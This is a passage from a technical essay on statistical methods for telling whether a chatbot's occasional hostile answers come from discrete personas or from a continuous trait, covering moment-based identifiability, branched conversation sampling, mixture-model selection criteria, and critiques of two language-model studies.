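For the personas, the entry for $k$ answers is $0.75 \times 0.05^k + 0.25 \times 0.65^k$. For the trait, it is the entry for $k - 1$ answers multiplied by $(0.274 + k - 1)/(1.370 + k - 1)$, where 1.370 is the sum of the two parameters.

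The first two rows are identical, so an observer can't tell these chatbots apart from conversations with one or two answers, however many are sampled. The third row differs by less than half a percentage point. An observer who looks only at how often all three answers are bad needs roughly 36,000 conversations to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With four answers per conversation, the observer needs about 3,800.

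The two chatbots also differ in how often one or two answers are bad, so an observer who looks only at the all-bad conversations wastes information. If the observer instead counts the bad answers in every conversation, about 3,700 conversations are enough with three answers each, and fewer than 800 with four. With ten answers each, about 30 are enough, largely because three or four bad answers would occur in 11% of conversations under the trait but only 3% under the personas.

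These figures are for telling one particular trait from one particular pair of personas, which is easier than the real problem. The trait's first three moments also match those of a different pair, in which one persona has a rate of 6.3% and a weight of 0.78 and the other has a rate of 69.3% and a weight of 0.22. With three answers per conversation, this pair produces the same distribution of answers as the trait. Someone who ran 3,700 such conversations and rejected the original pair would have no evidence against personas in general.

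Four answers remove this escape. Consider the average over conversations of

$$(p-0.05)^2(p-0.65)^2 .$$

The expression is a product of squares, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when $p$ is 0.05 or 0.65. Its average is therefore zero only if every conversation has one of those two rates. Multiplied out, it becomes

$$p^4 - 1.4p^3 + 0.555p^2 - 0.0455p + 0.00105625,$$

which contains no power of $p$ above the fourth. An observer can thus work out its average from the first four moments, and four answers per conversation supply those. For the two personas the average is exactly zero. For the trait it is about 0.0044.

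Any mixing distribution with the same first four moments as the two personas, whether discrete or continuous, must also give the expression an average of zero. It must therefore put all its probability on the same two rates, and the overall mean fixes the weights. With $K$ personas, the expression has $K$ squared factors, so its highest power is $2K$, which is why $2K$ answers are required. If the chatbot has the continuous trait, about 900 conversations with four answers each would be enough to reject every two-persona model, by the same standard of 80% and 5%.

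Four answers can confirm that the rates sit on two points, because no other distribution has the same first four moments. They cannot reveal the shape of a continuous trait, since many continuous distributions share the same four moments. *On identifiability of mixtures of independent distribution laws* (2014) extends this limit to different questions with several possible answers, and shows that the mixing distribution is not identifiable in general from any finite set of them. Two exact points are also an idealization. If persona B's rate varied between 64% and 66%, a strict test with enough data would reject two points, though most people would still say the chatbot had two personas.

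### Asking different questions

So far, each persona has misbehaved equally often on every question the observer asked. A real hostile persona might insult users often when they ask for relationship advice and seldom when they ask for recipes. Allman and colleagues cover this case with a theorem about three "views", meaning three observations that are independent once the component is fixed. Three questions are enough to recover all the weights and distributions for any known number of components, provided the components' distributions for each question are linearly independent.

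Two questions are not enough. The answers to two yes-or-no questions form a table with four cells that add up to one, so only three of its numbers are free. A two-persona model has five unknowns, which are one weight and each persona's two rates. With three questions, there are seven free numbers and seven unknowns. The theorem rests on a result by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal, which shows that under the right conditions a three-way table breaks down into components in only one way. A two-way table with two or more components always breaks down in more than one way.

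Counting unknowns can mislead, however. Allman and colleagues cite an example from Goodman with three classes and four yes-or-no questions. It has fewer unknowns (14) than free numbers (15), but the distributions the model can produce fill only 13 dimensions, so many different settings of the unknowns give the same data.

Yes-or-no questions also cause trouble when there are more than two personas, because the personas' answer distributions for any single question are then always linearly dependent. The solution is to group several questions and treat their answers as one observation with more possible values. Allman and colleagues show that $2\lceil \log_2 r \rceil + 1$ questions are enough for $r$ personas, where the brackets mean rounding up. Four personas need five questions and eight need seven. The result holds for all settings except a set that a randomly chosen setting has zero probability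 of falling in. This explains why biologists could use such models for years to classify bacteria, although statisticians knew that the models were not strictly identifiable.

An experimenter may want a guarantee that also covers the exceptional settings. Tahmasebi, Motahari and Maddah-Ali (2018) give one in *On the Identifiability of Finite Mixtures of Finite Product Measures*. With $K$ components, $2K-1$ questions always suffice if every pair of components differs on each of them. With fewer questions, some mixtures cannot be recovered by any method. Questions on which all the personas behave alike don't count toward the total, so a long questionnaire can contain few useful items.

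Allowing more than two possible replies can also reduce the number of answers needed per conversation. Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022), in *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*, showed that if every set of $k$ components out of the $m$ in the mixture is linearly independent, a group needs only $(2m-1)/(k-1)$ observations, rounded up. Suppose a chatbot has five personas and its replies can be polite, curt or insulting. If no three personas' reply frequencies lie on a straight line when plotted, then $k$ is 3 and five answers per conversation are enough, compared with nine if the answers were only yes or no.

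Allman and colleagues assume that the analyst knows the number of components. An analyst who already accepts that there are two personas can use their theorem to find out what each is like, but the theorem is not evidence for two personas rather than three or a continuous trait. Choosing the number of components requires separate criteria.

### A separate branch for each question

All these theorems require answers to be independent once the component is fixed, and answers in an ordinary conversation aren't. If a model answers ten questions in a row, an early insult can make later insults more likely, as in the urn example, and the answers could look as if they came from two personas.

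Statisticians have models for sequences, such as the hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state can change from one step to the next and each observation depends only on the current state. Allman and colleagues confirm that $2r-1$ consecutive observations are generally enough to recover a hidden Markov model with $r$ states. Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li (2023), in *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems*, also let each observation depend on the previous one. They treat every possible sequence of states as a component, so two states over ten steps give 1,024 components, and they prove that the model is identifiable when the steps follow suitably smooth normal distributions. Hulsman and colleagues extend this result beyond normal distributions but assume that the hidden states do not depend on past observations. A language model violates that assumption whenever its earlier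 output leads it to behave in a new way.

Experimenters on language models have a simpler option, because they can return to an earlier point in a conversation. They can start many conversations from one prompt, let each run for a few sentences or turns, and then keep these openings fixed. From each opening, they ask every question in a separate branch, so that no answer becomes part of the prefix for another. Psychologists cannot do this with people, who remember earlier questions. Since the prefix determines the probabilities of the next token, and each branch uses its own random numbers, the model's answers are independent given the opening. The rounding errors that Horace He traced to batch size are a small exception, which a server with fixed arithmetic would remove.

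The design also lets the experimenter estimate the hidden rate, which is the chance of a bad answer for a given opening and question, as closely as desired by running the same question in more branches. With four branches, an opening with a true rate of 65% gives estimates with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. With 100 branches, the standard deviation is less than 5 points, and for an opening with a true rate of 5% it is about 2 points. A chart of the estimated rates over many openings would then show two narrow groups for personas A and B, and a long spread for the continuous trait.

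Ye and Bickel studied this approach in general, for a method of finding related genes that repeats a random procedure many times for each gene. They showed that the average distance between the distribution of estimated rates and the true one is at most the sum of a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of repetitions per gene, and an error that depends on the number of genes. Openings correspond to genes here and branches to repetitions, so more openings cannot make up for too few branches. A million openings with four branches each would show the distribution of estimated rates very precisely, but sampling noise would still badly blur the underlying distribution.

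Asking questions on several topics shows whether the rates have a common cause. If each opening is plotted by its rates on two topics, two behavioural modes would produce two clusters, while a continuous trait would spread the openings along a line or curve. Without a common cause, the two rates would be unrelated.

The result depends on where the branch point is placed. In the game of twenty questions that Shanahan and colleagues describe, the chatbot has not settled on an object before it names one. A model could likewise settle on a persona only after it reads the experimenter's question. Every opening would then have the same 20% rate, because the model would settle on a persona separately in each branch. A longer opening gives the model more time to settle, but also to drift. If rates differ between long openings, something in the text already favors one kind of behaviour, but that could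 be an early chance remark rather than a hidden draw at the start. Finding where the difference arose requires following a response token by token.

### Why correlations cannot decide

Psychologists found long ago that correlations cannot distinguish types of people from continuous traits. The same problem arises with language models, where researchers who have a model's answers to many questions often begin by correlating them. They might find that conversations with a hostile answer about a recipe also tend to have a hostile answer about the law, and conclude that a hostile persona produced both. But the same correlation could arise if hostility varied continuously from one conversation to the next.

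The two models they compared are the latent profile model and the factor model. In a latent profile model each person belongs to one of $K$ classes. Each class has its own average on every measure, and within a class the measures are unrelated. In a factor model each person has a level on one or more continuous traits, and every measure is a weighted sum of those levels plus noise. Bartholomew, and Molenaar and von Eye in 1994, pointed out that a model with $K$ classes and one with $K-1$ factors can imply the same averages and the same covariances. (A covariance is a correlation before rescaling.)

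With two classes the algebra is short. Let the classes have weights $w$ and $1-w$, and let $d_i$ be the difference between their averages on measure $i$. The covariance between two measures is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_i, x_j) = w(1-w)\,d_i d_j .$$

In a factor model with one trait of variance 1, the covariance between measures $i$ and $j$ is $\lambda_i\lambda_j$, where $\lambda_i$ is the weight of the trait in measure $i$. Setting $\lambda_i = \sqrt{w(1-w)}\,d_i$ makes this equal to the two-class mixture's covariance, $w(1-w)\,d_i d_j$, for every pair of measures. The general rule has $K-1$ factors because the differences between the $K$ class averages and the overall average sum to zero when weighted by class share, so any $K-1$ of them determine the last.

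The chatbot with personas A and B and the chatbot with the beta trait have the same correlation between any two answers from the same conversation: 0.0675/0.16, or about 0.42. A researcher could ask a hundred questions and compute all 4,950 correlations without finding a difference between the chatbots. High correlations would be evidence of a common cause, but they would not show whether that cause has two levels or a continuous range.

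The difference appears only in the joint distribution of three or more answers. Vandermeulen and Scott (2015), in *On The Identifiability of Mixture Models from Grouped Samples*, warn that splitting groups into pairs or triplets may severely limit what an analyst can learn. *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile model* (2011) finds that the two models are no longer equivalent when analysts fit them to the full joint distribution of the measures. A two-class model with normal classes can then underestimate the covariances in the data, though not the variances. This misfit helps to distinguish the models, but it depends on assuming normal classes, and judge scores may not satisfy that assumption.

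### When components are close together

Identifiability does not depend on how far apart the components are. In theory, four answers per conversation can distinguish a mixture of two personas from any other mixture, whether their rates are 5% and 65% or 19% and 21%. In practice, the number of conversations needed rises very steeply as the gap between the rates shrinks.

Suppose the personas' rates are 12.5% and 42.5%, with the same weights as before. The average is still 20%, but the gap between the rates has halved from 60 points to 30. With two answers per conversation, an observer now needs about 750 conversations, up from about 50, to show that the rate varies at all. With four answers per conversation, an observer needs roughly 50,000 conversations, up from roughly 900, to reject every two-persona model when the rate actually follows a beta distribution with the same mean and variance.

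It is much easier to show that conversations differ than to show that they come in two kinds. The required number of conversations is inversely proportional to the square of the difference the observer is trying to detect. Variation in the rate changes the second moment by an amount proportional to the square of the gap between the two rates, $a$ and $b$, so the number of conversations needed to detect it is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the gap. Evidence against there being only two rates comes from the average of $(p-a)^2(p-b)^2$. For a trait with a similarly small spread, that average is proportional to the fourth power of the gap, so the required number is inversely proportional to the eighth power. When the gap is already small, halving it therefore multiplies the number of conversations needed by about 16 for detecting variation and by about 256 for testing whether there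 are only two rates.

When the gap between rates is small, adding branches requires less sampling than adding openings. The error in an opening's estimated rate shrinks with the square root of the number of branches, so distinguishing rates half as far apart with the same clarity takes only four times as many branches. Rates of 12.5% and 42.5% are easy to tell apart with 100 branches per opening. For rates of 18.75% and 23.75%, 100 branches leave an error of about 4 points on each estimate, nearly as large as the 5-point gap, and reducing the error to 1 point takes about 1,600 branches.

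## How many components, or none

An analyst has to estimate the number of components from the chatbot's replies. Depaoli, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Model Selection Indices for Class Enumeration*, call this one of the "most critical and error-prone steps" in their field, which looks for groups of people who change in different ways over time. The estimate can depend on the sample size and on the shape the analyst assumes for a component. There may also be no components, only a trait that varies continuously.

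Song and Hong (2026), in *Latent Class Analysis of Digital Content Use Contexts in AI-Generated Synthetic Personas*, took a million AI-written profiles of fictional Koreans from a data set that NVIDIA had released. For each profile, they recorded whether the text mentions watching online video, sharing on social media, gaming, reading webtoons or e-books, and listening to music or podcasts. They then fitted models with one to five latent classes, the psychologists' term for components. In these models, the five yes-or-no marks are independent within each class.

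### Why another component never hurts the fit

Fitting programs search for the settings that give the observed data the highest probability. The logarithm of that probability is the log-likelihood, $\ell$. A three-class model can reproduce any two-class model by giving the third class zero weight or making it a copy of another class. Its best fit therefore cannot be worse, and chance irregularities in the data nearly always make it slightly better, so choosing by fit alone would always favor the largest model tried. In Song and Hong's data, $\ell$ rises at every step, from −1,476,402 with one class to −1,463,979 with five.

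For most models, statisticians use a likelihood-ratio test to check whether an improvement is larger than chance would produce. If the smaller model is true, twice the gain in $\ell$ follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each extra parameter. The proof assumes that the true parameter values lie in the interior of the larger model's range, so that estimates can err in either direction. A mixture violates this assumption when there is really only one component, because the second component's weight is then zero, which is the edge of its range, and the estimate can only err upward.

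Suppose the analyst knows exactly what the second component would look like and only has to estimate its weight. If there is really only one component, the best estimate of the weight is zero about half the time, and so is the gain. Otherwise, twice the gain follows the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. For a 5% risk of a false alarm, the correct cut-off for twice the gain is therefore 2.71 rather than the usual 3.84.

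In practice the analyst doesn't know where the second component lies. If its weight is zero, its location has no effect on the data, but the program still searches every location for the one that happens to improve the fit most. John Hartigan showed in 1985 that when there is only one normal component and the second one's mean can be anywhere, twice the gain has no limiting distribution and grows very slowly toward infinity as data accumulate.

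If the widths of normal components can vary, one component can shrink onto a single data point, or onto a judge score that many replies share, and $\ell$ then rises without limit. Programs prevent this by setting a minimum width, but that minimum can affect how many components they find.

### What each criterion rewards

Information criteria avoid the test by charging a price for each parameter. The two most common are Akaike's (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For a model with $q$ free parameters and $N$ observations,

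$$\mathrm{AIC} = -2\ell + 2q, \qquad \mathrm{BIC} = -2\ell + q \ln N,$$

and the analyst chooses the model with the lowest value. AIC estimates how well a model would predict new data from the same source, so it accepts an extra component that improves prediction even slightly. BIC approximates a Bayesian comparison of how probable the models are. With a million observations it charges 13.8 per parameter where AIC charges 2.

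The integrated completed likelihood (ICL) adds a charge for uncertainty about which class each observation belongs to. If $\tau_{ik}$ is the probability that observation $i$ belongs to class $k$, then

$$\mathrm{ICL} = \mathrm{BIC} - 2\sum_i \sum_k \tau_{ik} \ln \tau_{ik}.$$

The added term is zero when every observation clearly belongs to one class, and large when the classes overlap. Models with well-separated classes therefore score better on ICL, and choosing by ICL may miss a real component that overlaps with its neighbor, as men's and women's heights do.

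The criteria rank the models differently on Song and Hong's data. The table shows how far each model is above the lowest value in each column. The ICL column is calculated from the classification certainty Song and Hong report.

| Classes | Free parameters | AIC | BIC | ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 24,798 | 24,567 | about 15,000 |
| 2 | 11 | 9,326 | 9,166 | 0 |
| 3 | 17 | 803 | 713 | about 1.3 million |
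| 4 | 23 | 19 | 0 | about 1.0 million |
| 5 | 29 | 0 | 52 | about 1.7 million |

AIC selects five classes, BIC four and ICL two. The two-class model sorts the profiles with almost perfect certainty, but it has evidently just split them by whether they mention online video. Its smaller class holds 41.5% of the profiles, exactly the share that mentions online video.

The number of classes BIC selects also depends on the sample size, $N$. The improvement in fit from an extra class grows in proportion to $N$, while the penalty for adding it grows only with the logarithm of $N$. If the proportions in the data stayed the same, BIC would select two classes for a sample of 5,000 profiles, three for 50,000, four for a million and five for five million.

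Two tests repair the likelihood-ratio test by replacing the chi-square distribution. The Lo-Mendell-Rubin test, from 2001, compares a model with $K$ classes to one with $K-1$ and takes its cut-off from the distribution of a weighted sum of chi-square variables. Critics object that its proof requires conditions that mixtures don't meet. Programs also compute the test differently. In one teaching data set, the p-value for adding a third class was 0.15 in Mplus and below 0.001 in LatentGOLD. In Song and Hong's data, every step up to five classes had a p-value below 0.001, so the test gave no reason to stop adding classes.

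The bootstrap test needs no formula for the cut-off. The analyst fits both models and records the gain, then simulates many data sets from the fitted $(K-1)$-class model and fits both models to each of those. If the recorded gain exceeds nearly all the simulated ones, the analyst rejects $K-1$ classes of the assumed shape. There could be another class, or the classes could have a different shape.

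Karen Nylund, Tihomir Asparouhov and Bengt Muthén compared these methods in a 2007 simulation study, which is still the one psychologists cite most on the subject. They generated data with a known number of classes, usually three or four, in samples of 200, 500 and 1,000. They varied the number of measures (8, 10 or 15), the relative sizes of the classes and how clearly the measures separated them. AIC rarely found the right number and often chose too many classes. BIC was the best of the information criteria, though it did poorly with ten measures in the smallest samples. The bootstrap test was the most consistent method overall. However, most of the classes were well separated, and the simulated data had the component shapes the fitted models assumed.

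Other simulations rank the methods similarly but give very different success rates. In one, reported in *An Investigation of Growth Mixture Models for Studying the Flynn Effect*, BIC chose correctly 99.8% of the time, ICL 89.5%, AIC 57.1% and the Lo-Mendell-Rubin test 54.4%. Elsewhere, with less distinct classes, information criteria have found two real classes less than a fifth of the time. *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology* warns that BIC tends to find too few classes in samples under 300. A researcher who samples 100 replies to a prompt should therefore not treat BIC selecting one component as evidence against a rare second persona.

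Christine Keribin proved in 2000 that, as the sample grows, BIC selects the true number of components with probability one if certain assumptions hold. The data must come from a finite mixture of exactly the assumed family, and the number of components must have a known upper limit. The parameters must also be bounded, and certain smoothness conditions must be met. An experimenter can set the limit and the bounds in advance, but can't ensure that a judge's scores follow a normal curve within each component.

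### When the assumed shape is slightly wrong

A full Bayesian analysis starts with a prior probability for each possible number of components, then updates these probabilities with the data to get a posterior distribution. Agostino Nobile showed in 1994 that if the assumed shape is exactly right, the posterior concentrates on the true number. Jeffrey Miller and Matthew Harrison recommended this approach in 2018. They had earlier shown that under a popular alternative, the Dirichlet process mixture, the posterior does not concentrate on the true number even when the shape is right.

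When the shape is wrong, the result reverses. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*, proved that for every number $k$,

$$P(K = k \mid x_1, \dots, x_N) \to 0 \quad \text{as } N \to \infty.$$

The posterior probability keeps moving to larger numbers of components and never settles, however small the error in the components' assumed shape. The theorem requires that mixtures of the assumed components can approximate the true distribution arbitrarily closely, and that the components meet some regularity conditions, which normal curves do.

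For example, scores from a single component might follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp point in the middle and long tails on both sides. A normal curve has a round top and thin tails, so it fits badly in both places. Two normal curves with the same center fit much better, because a narrow one can fit the point while a wide one covers the tails. A third improves the fit further, and because no finite number of normal curves matches the shape exactly, adding another can always help.

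The BIC penalty per score for these corrections falls as data accumulate. For Laplace scores, the second normal curve raises the log-likelihood by roughly 0.06 per score, so BIC favors two curves after about a hundred scores. The remaining misfit is less than 0.01 per score, but that is enough for BIC to favor a third curve after a few thousand. An analyst who interprets the components as personas would report that the same model has one persona in a small pilot study, two in a larger main experiment and three in a still larger follow-up.

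The proof has two steps. First, with enough data, the posterior concentrates on distributions very close to the true one. Second, mixtures with at most $k$ components can't come arbitrarily close to a distribution that isn't such a mixture. So whatever $k$ is, the posterior eventually puts almost no probability on mixtures with at most $k$ components.

Cai and colleagues tested normal mixtures on artificial data sets of 50 to 10,000 points. When the data came from one or two normal components, the posterior concentrated on the right number. The inferred number of components kept rising with sample size when the data came from one or two Laplace components, and also when 99% came from two normal components and 1% from a Laplace distribution.

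The same pattern appeared in real data. Biologists had measured gene activity in 3,008 mouse brain cells and had an independent classification of the cell types. The mixture model found the accepted number of types with 100 cells, but found more and more as the number of cells grew. The same happened with a smaller set of 203 human lung samples. Setting an upper limit on the number of components doesn't solve the problem, because the posterior then typically concentrates at the limit.

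A component's shape includes how its measures are related. *A discomfort-informed adaptive Gibbs sampler for finite mixture models* (2025) gives an example with 1,000 points from four clusters. The analysis required the two measures to be unrelated within each component, and all the methods tested found five clusters. Latent class models such as Song and Hong's make the same assumption, so if a persona's insults and sarcasm rise and fall together, such a model may split the persona into a mild class and a severe one.

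Branching from a fixed opening removes part of the difficulty, because the number of bad answers to one question then follows a binomial distribution by design. But a persona's rate of bad answers can still vary a little between openings, and with enough data, fitting that variation will again require extra components.

### Robust alternatives

One reply is to stop treating the model as exactly true. The coarsened posterior, which Miller and David Dunson introduced in 2019, asks whether the data are close to something the model could produce. In the usual approximation, the analyst raises each observation's likelihood to the power

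$$\frac{\alpha}{N+\alpha},$$

where a smaller $\alpha$ allows for a larger error. With $\alpha = 500$, ten thousand replies count for as much as 476 would in an ordinary analysis, and a million count for just under 500. The evidence for a small correction then stops growing, so it can't buy another component merely because the sample is large.

The method applies one tolerance to the whole mixture. *Structurally Aware Robust Model Selection for Mixtures* (Li and Huggins, 2024) found that it can still split a component whose shape differs from the assumed one much more than its neighbor's does. Choosing $\alpha$ also takes dozens of slow computations, and the analyst has to discard very small clusters afterward.

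Discarding small clusters is a serious drawback in a search for rare personas. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) uses a related method to recover the correct three clusters in artificial data, but only after removing every component with a weight of 0.1 or less. That rule would delete a hostile persona that appears in 5% of conversations. Depaoli and colleagues warn that an analysis may also miss a small class if its prior assumes classes of equal size.

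Li and Huggins propose to check each component separately. The analyst fits a model for each $K$, assigns the observations to components and measures the mismatch $D_k$ between component $k$ and the $n_k$ observations assigned to it. The best $K$ is the one that minimizes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k \max(0,\, D_k - \rho) + \lambda K.$$

The method does not penalize a mismatch smaller than $\rho$, so an extra component that only corrects small errors of shape adds the penalty $\lambda$ and brings no benefit. They proved that the method finds the true number of components in large samples if each true component can be fitted to within $\rho$ and models with too few components fit clearly worse.

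Choosing $\rho$ is difficult because it has to come from outside the data. Li and Huggins suggest using a small set of expert-labelled examples. Experimenters on language models can produce such examples themselves by instructing the model to play a single hostile character. They could then collect a few thousand judge scores and measure how far their distribution departs from a normal curve. That departure would be a reasonable first guess for $\rho$, though an instructed character may vary less than one that appears unprompted.

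A second approach is to let each component take a flexible shape. But if a component can have any shape, one component fits every data set, and counting components becomes meaningless. The analyst therefore has to limit the shape, for example to a single peak, and the number of components then depends on that limit. Cai and colleagues add that nobody has worked out how the posterior number of components behaves when the components are themselves mixtures. Having several independent answers per conversation helps, because Vandermeulen and Scott's theorem on grouped observations needs no assumption about shape.

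Held-out prediction, the third approach, means fitting the model to one part of the data and checking how well it predicts the rest. This exposes components that only fit chance irregularities, but not those that correct a wrong shape, because the same misfit appears in both parts of the data. For example, two normal curves predict new scores from a single Laplace component better than one does. *Divergence-Minimization for Latent-Structure Models* (2025) combines splitting with a robust criterion. It uses one part of the data to select the number of components and another to compute the estimates, then settles the number by majority vote over many splits. Splitting keeps the estimates valid after a search through many models, but only the robust criterion protects against a wrong shape.

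Replication on new samples has the same limitation if the researcher changes only the random numbers, because a group that reflects the shape of the judge's scale will return every time. Changing the judge, the topic or the wording of the questions is more informative. A hostile persona should keep about the same weight under those changes, whereas a class that only reflects the shape of the data or the measurement will probably change in size or vanish. Another easy check, which follows from the theorem of Cai and colleagues, is to fit the model to 500, 5,000 and 50,000 replies and see whether the number of components keeps rising.

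### A continuous trait as a rival

All the criteria so far compare one number of components with another. If the underlying trait is continuous, every model in the comparison is wrong, but the analyst will still choose one. A BIC that keeps falling as classes are added is one sign of this problem. A reply in the Mplus forum thread *Diverging LMR and BLRT p-values* suggests that when BIC has no distinct minimum, a factor model or a hybrid may suit the data better.

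The comparison therefore has to include the continuous trait from the start. A factor model describes that trait. Correlations alone can't distinguish a factor model from latent classes, but the full pattern of answers can. A factor mixture model combines the two, dividing people into classes and letting those within each class vary along a trait. For a chatbot, it could describe a friendly and a hostile mode of behaviour, with hostility ranging from mild to severe within the hostile mode.

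In a 2006 simulation study, Gitta Lubke and Michael Neale tested whether such comparisons work. They generated data from models with classes, with continuous factors and with both, then fitted all the types to each data set. Considering only latent class models could lead to too many classes when the data came from a continuous factor, and considering only factor models could lead to too many factors when the data came from separate classes. Comparing all the types usually identified the right one if the classes were far enough apart and each contained enough people.

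Taxometric analysis, which the psychologist Paul Meehl began to develop in the 1960s, addresses the same question without fitting a mixture. Suppose a researcher has measured hostility on three topics in each of many conversations. The researcher sorts the conversations by hostility on the first topic, divides them into slices, and calculates the covariance between hostility on the other two topics within each slice.

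With two types of conversation, the two-class formula gives a covariance of $s(1-s)d_1d_2$ in a slice where a share $s$ is hostile. If the types differ by 40 points on both topics, the covariance is 76 in a slice that is 5% hostile, 400 in one that is 50% hostile and 76 in one that is 95% hostile. A chart of covariance across the slices therefore rises to a peak and then falls. If hostility is instead a single continuous trait with normally distributed scores, the chart is roughly flat. When there are two types but the hostile one is rare, the peak is at the far end of the chart, in slices that contain few conversations.

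Real charts are seldom so clear, and skewed scores can produce a false peak. Newer studies therefore simulate two comparison data sets, one with types and one with a continuous trait, each matching the score distributions of the real data. An index from 0 to 1 then shows which simulated chart is more like the real one. Values above 0.5 favor types, and values near 0.5 are ambiguous.

A 2020 meta-analysis by Nick Haslam and colleagues collected 317 findings from this method, drawn from 183 articles on personality, mental disorders and other differences between people. Five times as many findings favored a continuous trait as favored types. None of the 17 subject areas favored types overall. Six candidate types, including autism, problem gambling and alcohol use disorder, remained plausible because independent studies had mostly supported them.

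The meta-analysis also covered 185 older findings from studies without the comparison index. Studies with the index were 4.88 times as likely to favor a continuous trait, after adjusting for subject area. Haslam and colleagues concluded that many of the earlier types were spurious. The five-to-one ratio is weak evidence about language models, because they learn from text by and about many separate characters. The effect of the index is more relevant because it suggests how often a claimed type disappears when researchers test the continuous alternative fairly.

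### Two studies of language models

Song and Hong chose four classes. One centers on watching video (20.8% of profiles), one on reading (3.8%) and one on listening (2.1%). Profiles in the fourth class (73.3%) mention little besides video. A million records would make almost any extra class statistically significant, so they decided in advance to accept a new class only if it showed a new combination of activities. They rejected the five-class model because it mostly split an existing class.

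Song and Hong chose four classes and could not have used many more. Five yes-or-no marks have 32 possible patterns and so 31 free proportions. A six-class model has 35 parameters, so many different settings of them would fit equally well, as Song and Hong point out. The bound from Allman and colleagues is stricter, guaranteeing that five such marks can recover up to four classes.

The number of classes also depends on how they turned the text into marks. BIC was lowest at three classes with a shorter list of search terms, but the criteria were still improving at five with a longer list. At a million records, neither of the larger models passes a test of exact fit. The five-class model fails with a p-value of about 0.001, although its predicted counts for the 32 patterns differ from the real ones by a total of only 394 profiles.

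Song and Hong compared only models with different numbers of classes, not models with continuous traits. A model with two continuous traits would have 14 parameters, nine fewer than the four-class model, and might or might not fit as well. The data show signs of gradual change. The share of profiles that mention anything besides video falls steadily with the character's age, from 49.4% under 30 to 31.0%, 18.3%, 8.3%, 5.2% and 2.3% at 70 and over. The generating model based each profile on attributes that included age, so the classes partly capture differences between prompts. Song and Hong acknowledge that their classes "do not guarantee that discrete groups exist".

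The other study, *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (Carson and Reisizadeh, 2025), makes the stronger claim that models switch between four hidden regimes as they reason. Carson and Reisizadeh recorded the internal activations of eight models at the end of each sentence, covering about 40,000 steps from one sentence to the next. A single linear rule predicted about half the variation in the next sentence's activations. The distribution of the rule's errors had several peaks, so they reduced the errors to 40 dimensions and fitted a mixture of normal components.

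Carson and Reisizadeh justify using four regimes by writing that BIC and AIC "suggest K=4" and that four regimes keep the model simple and tractable. They give no BIC or AIC values for other numbers of regimes. They also describe the true pattern of peaks as more complex than four regimes can capture. The theorem of Cai and colleagues predicts that, in this situation, more data will bring more components.

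When BIC selects four components, that number could reflect the size of the data set. If each component has its own mean and its own full set of variances and covariances in 40 dimensions, a fifth component adds 861 parameters. With 40,000 steps, adding it improves BIC only if the log-likelihood rises by more than 0.11 per step. With 400,000 steps, a gain of 0.014 per step is enough.

Two other choices could have produced separate groups. The corpus combined eight models and several sets of questions, so some components might correspond to models or tasks. Carson and Reisizadeh found that a switching model trained on Llama-2-70B's solutions to math problems predicted 73% of the variation for Llama-2-70B on the same task, but only 37% for Mistral-7B on a different one. They also discarded steps smaller than a set threshold, which can leave a gap in a smooth distribution.

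The best evidence for the regimes is held-out prediction. A model with four regimes predicted 74% of the variation in new data, compared with 58% for a model with one. But a single regime allows only one linear rule, and several linear rules can approximate a smooth curve better than one can, so the improvement would also appear if the activations followed a curve with no switching. A fairer test is to compare the regimes with a model that can fit smooth curves, such as a recurrent neural network. Carson and Reisizadeh did this with a three-regime model in a second experiment, on false claims such as myths about vaccines. For Llama-2-70B, the regimes predicted about 72% of the variation and the network at most 58%. That favors switching, though they tested only one continuous model.

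In that experiment, the researchers inserted misleading prompts at chosen points and tracked how far the model accepted the false claim. Acceptance scores clustered near 0 and 1, which suggested a factual regime, a misinformed regime and a transitional regime between them. BIC on validation data also supported three regimes. However, each misleading prompt changed the model's prefix, so a jump in the score after it is a response to new text rather than a spontaneous switch.

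The score itself can also create the two peaks. It is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False", and if the model gives the two words scores of $z_T$ and $z_F$ at temperature 1, that equals

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_T - z_F)}}.$$

This is the same S-shaped formula that turned a single normal curve into a chart with a peak at each end. A difference of 3 between the two scores already gives 0.95, and a difference of −3 gives 0.05. Plotting $z_T - z_F$ without the formula would show whether the valley between the two groups remains.

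## False groups from skewed scores, mixed prompts and serving systems

The valley in Carson and Reisizadeh's scores could come from separate regimes or from a formula that bends one smooth curve. Karl Pearson faced a similar ambiguity in the 1890s. The zoologist Walter Weldon had measured the foreheads of 1,000 female shore crabs from the Bay of Naples and found that their breadth followed a lopsided curve. In 1894 Pearson showed that two overlapping normal curves would fit it, as if the sample contained two races of crab. A year later he published a family of skewed curves for populations of a single kind. He then asked how to tell a truly skewed curve from a compound of two normal ones without a prior reason to suspect a mixture. He had looked for a property of the moments that only a compound could have, but found none.

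### One skewed curve or two normal ones

Suppose a chatbot answers the same question many times, and the natural logarithm of its word count follows a normal curve. The replies form a single group, and their word counts have a lognormal distribution, with a long tail to the right. If the median is 200 words and the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, about two-thirds of the replies have between 121 and 330 words.

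An analyst who assumes that each component is normal will find two components. The best single normal curve has a mean of 227 words and a standard deviation of 121, and it fits badly, predicting that 3% of replies have fewer than zero words. Two normal curves fit much better. One can account for 72% of the replies, with a mean of 183 words and a standard deviation of 67, and the other for 28%, with a mean of 340 and a standard deviation of 152. The second curve raises the log-likelihood by about 0.14 per reply. With 200 replies, twice the total gain is about 58, well above the BIC penalty of 15.9 for the three extra parameters. The analyst might then report a terse persona and a talkative one.

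The lognormal curve fits even better than the pair of normal curves, by about 0.04 per reply, and has two parameters instead of five. If the analyst had included it, BIC would have favored it over the pair by roughly 30 points. The analyst could therefore have answered Pearson's question here, but only by thinking to try the right curve.

### Bauer and Curran's warning

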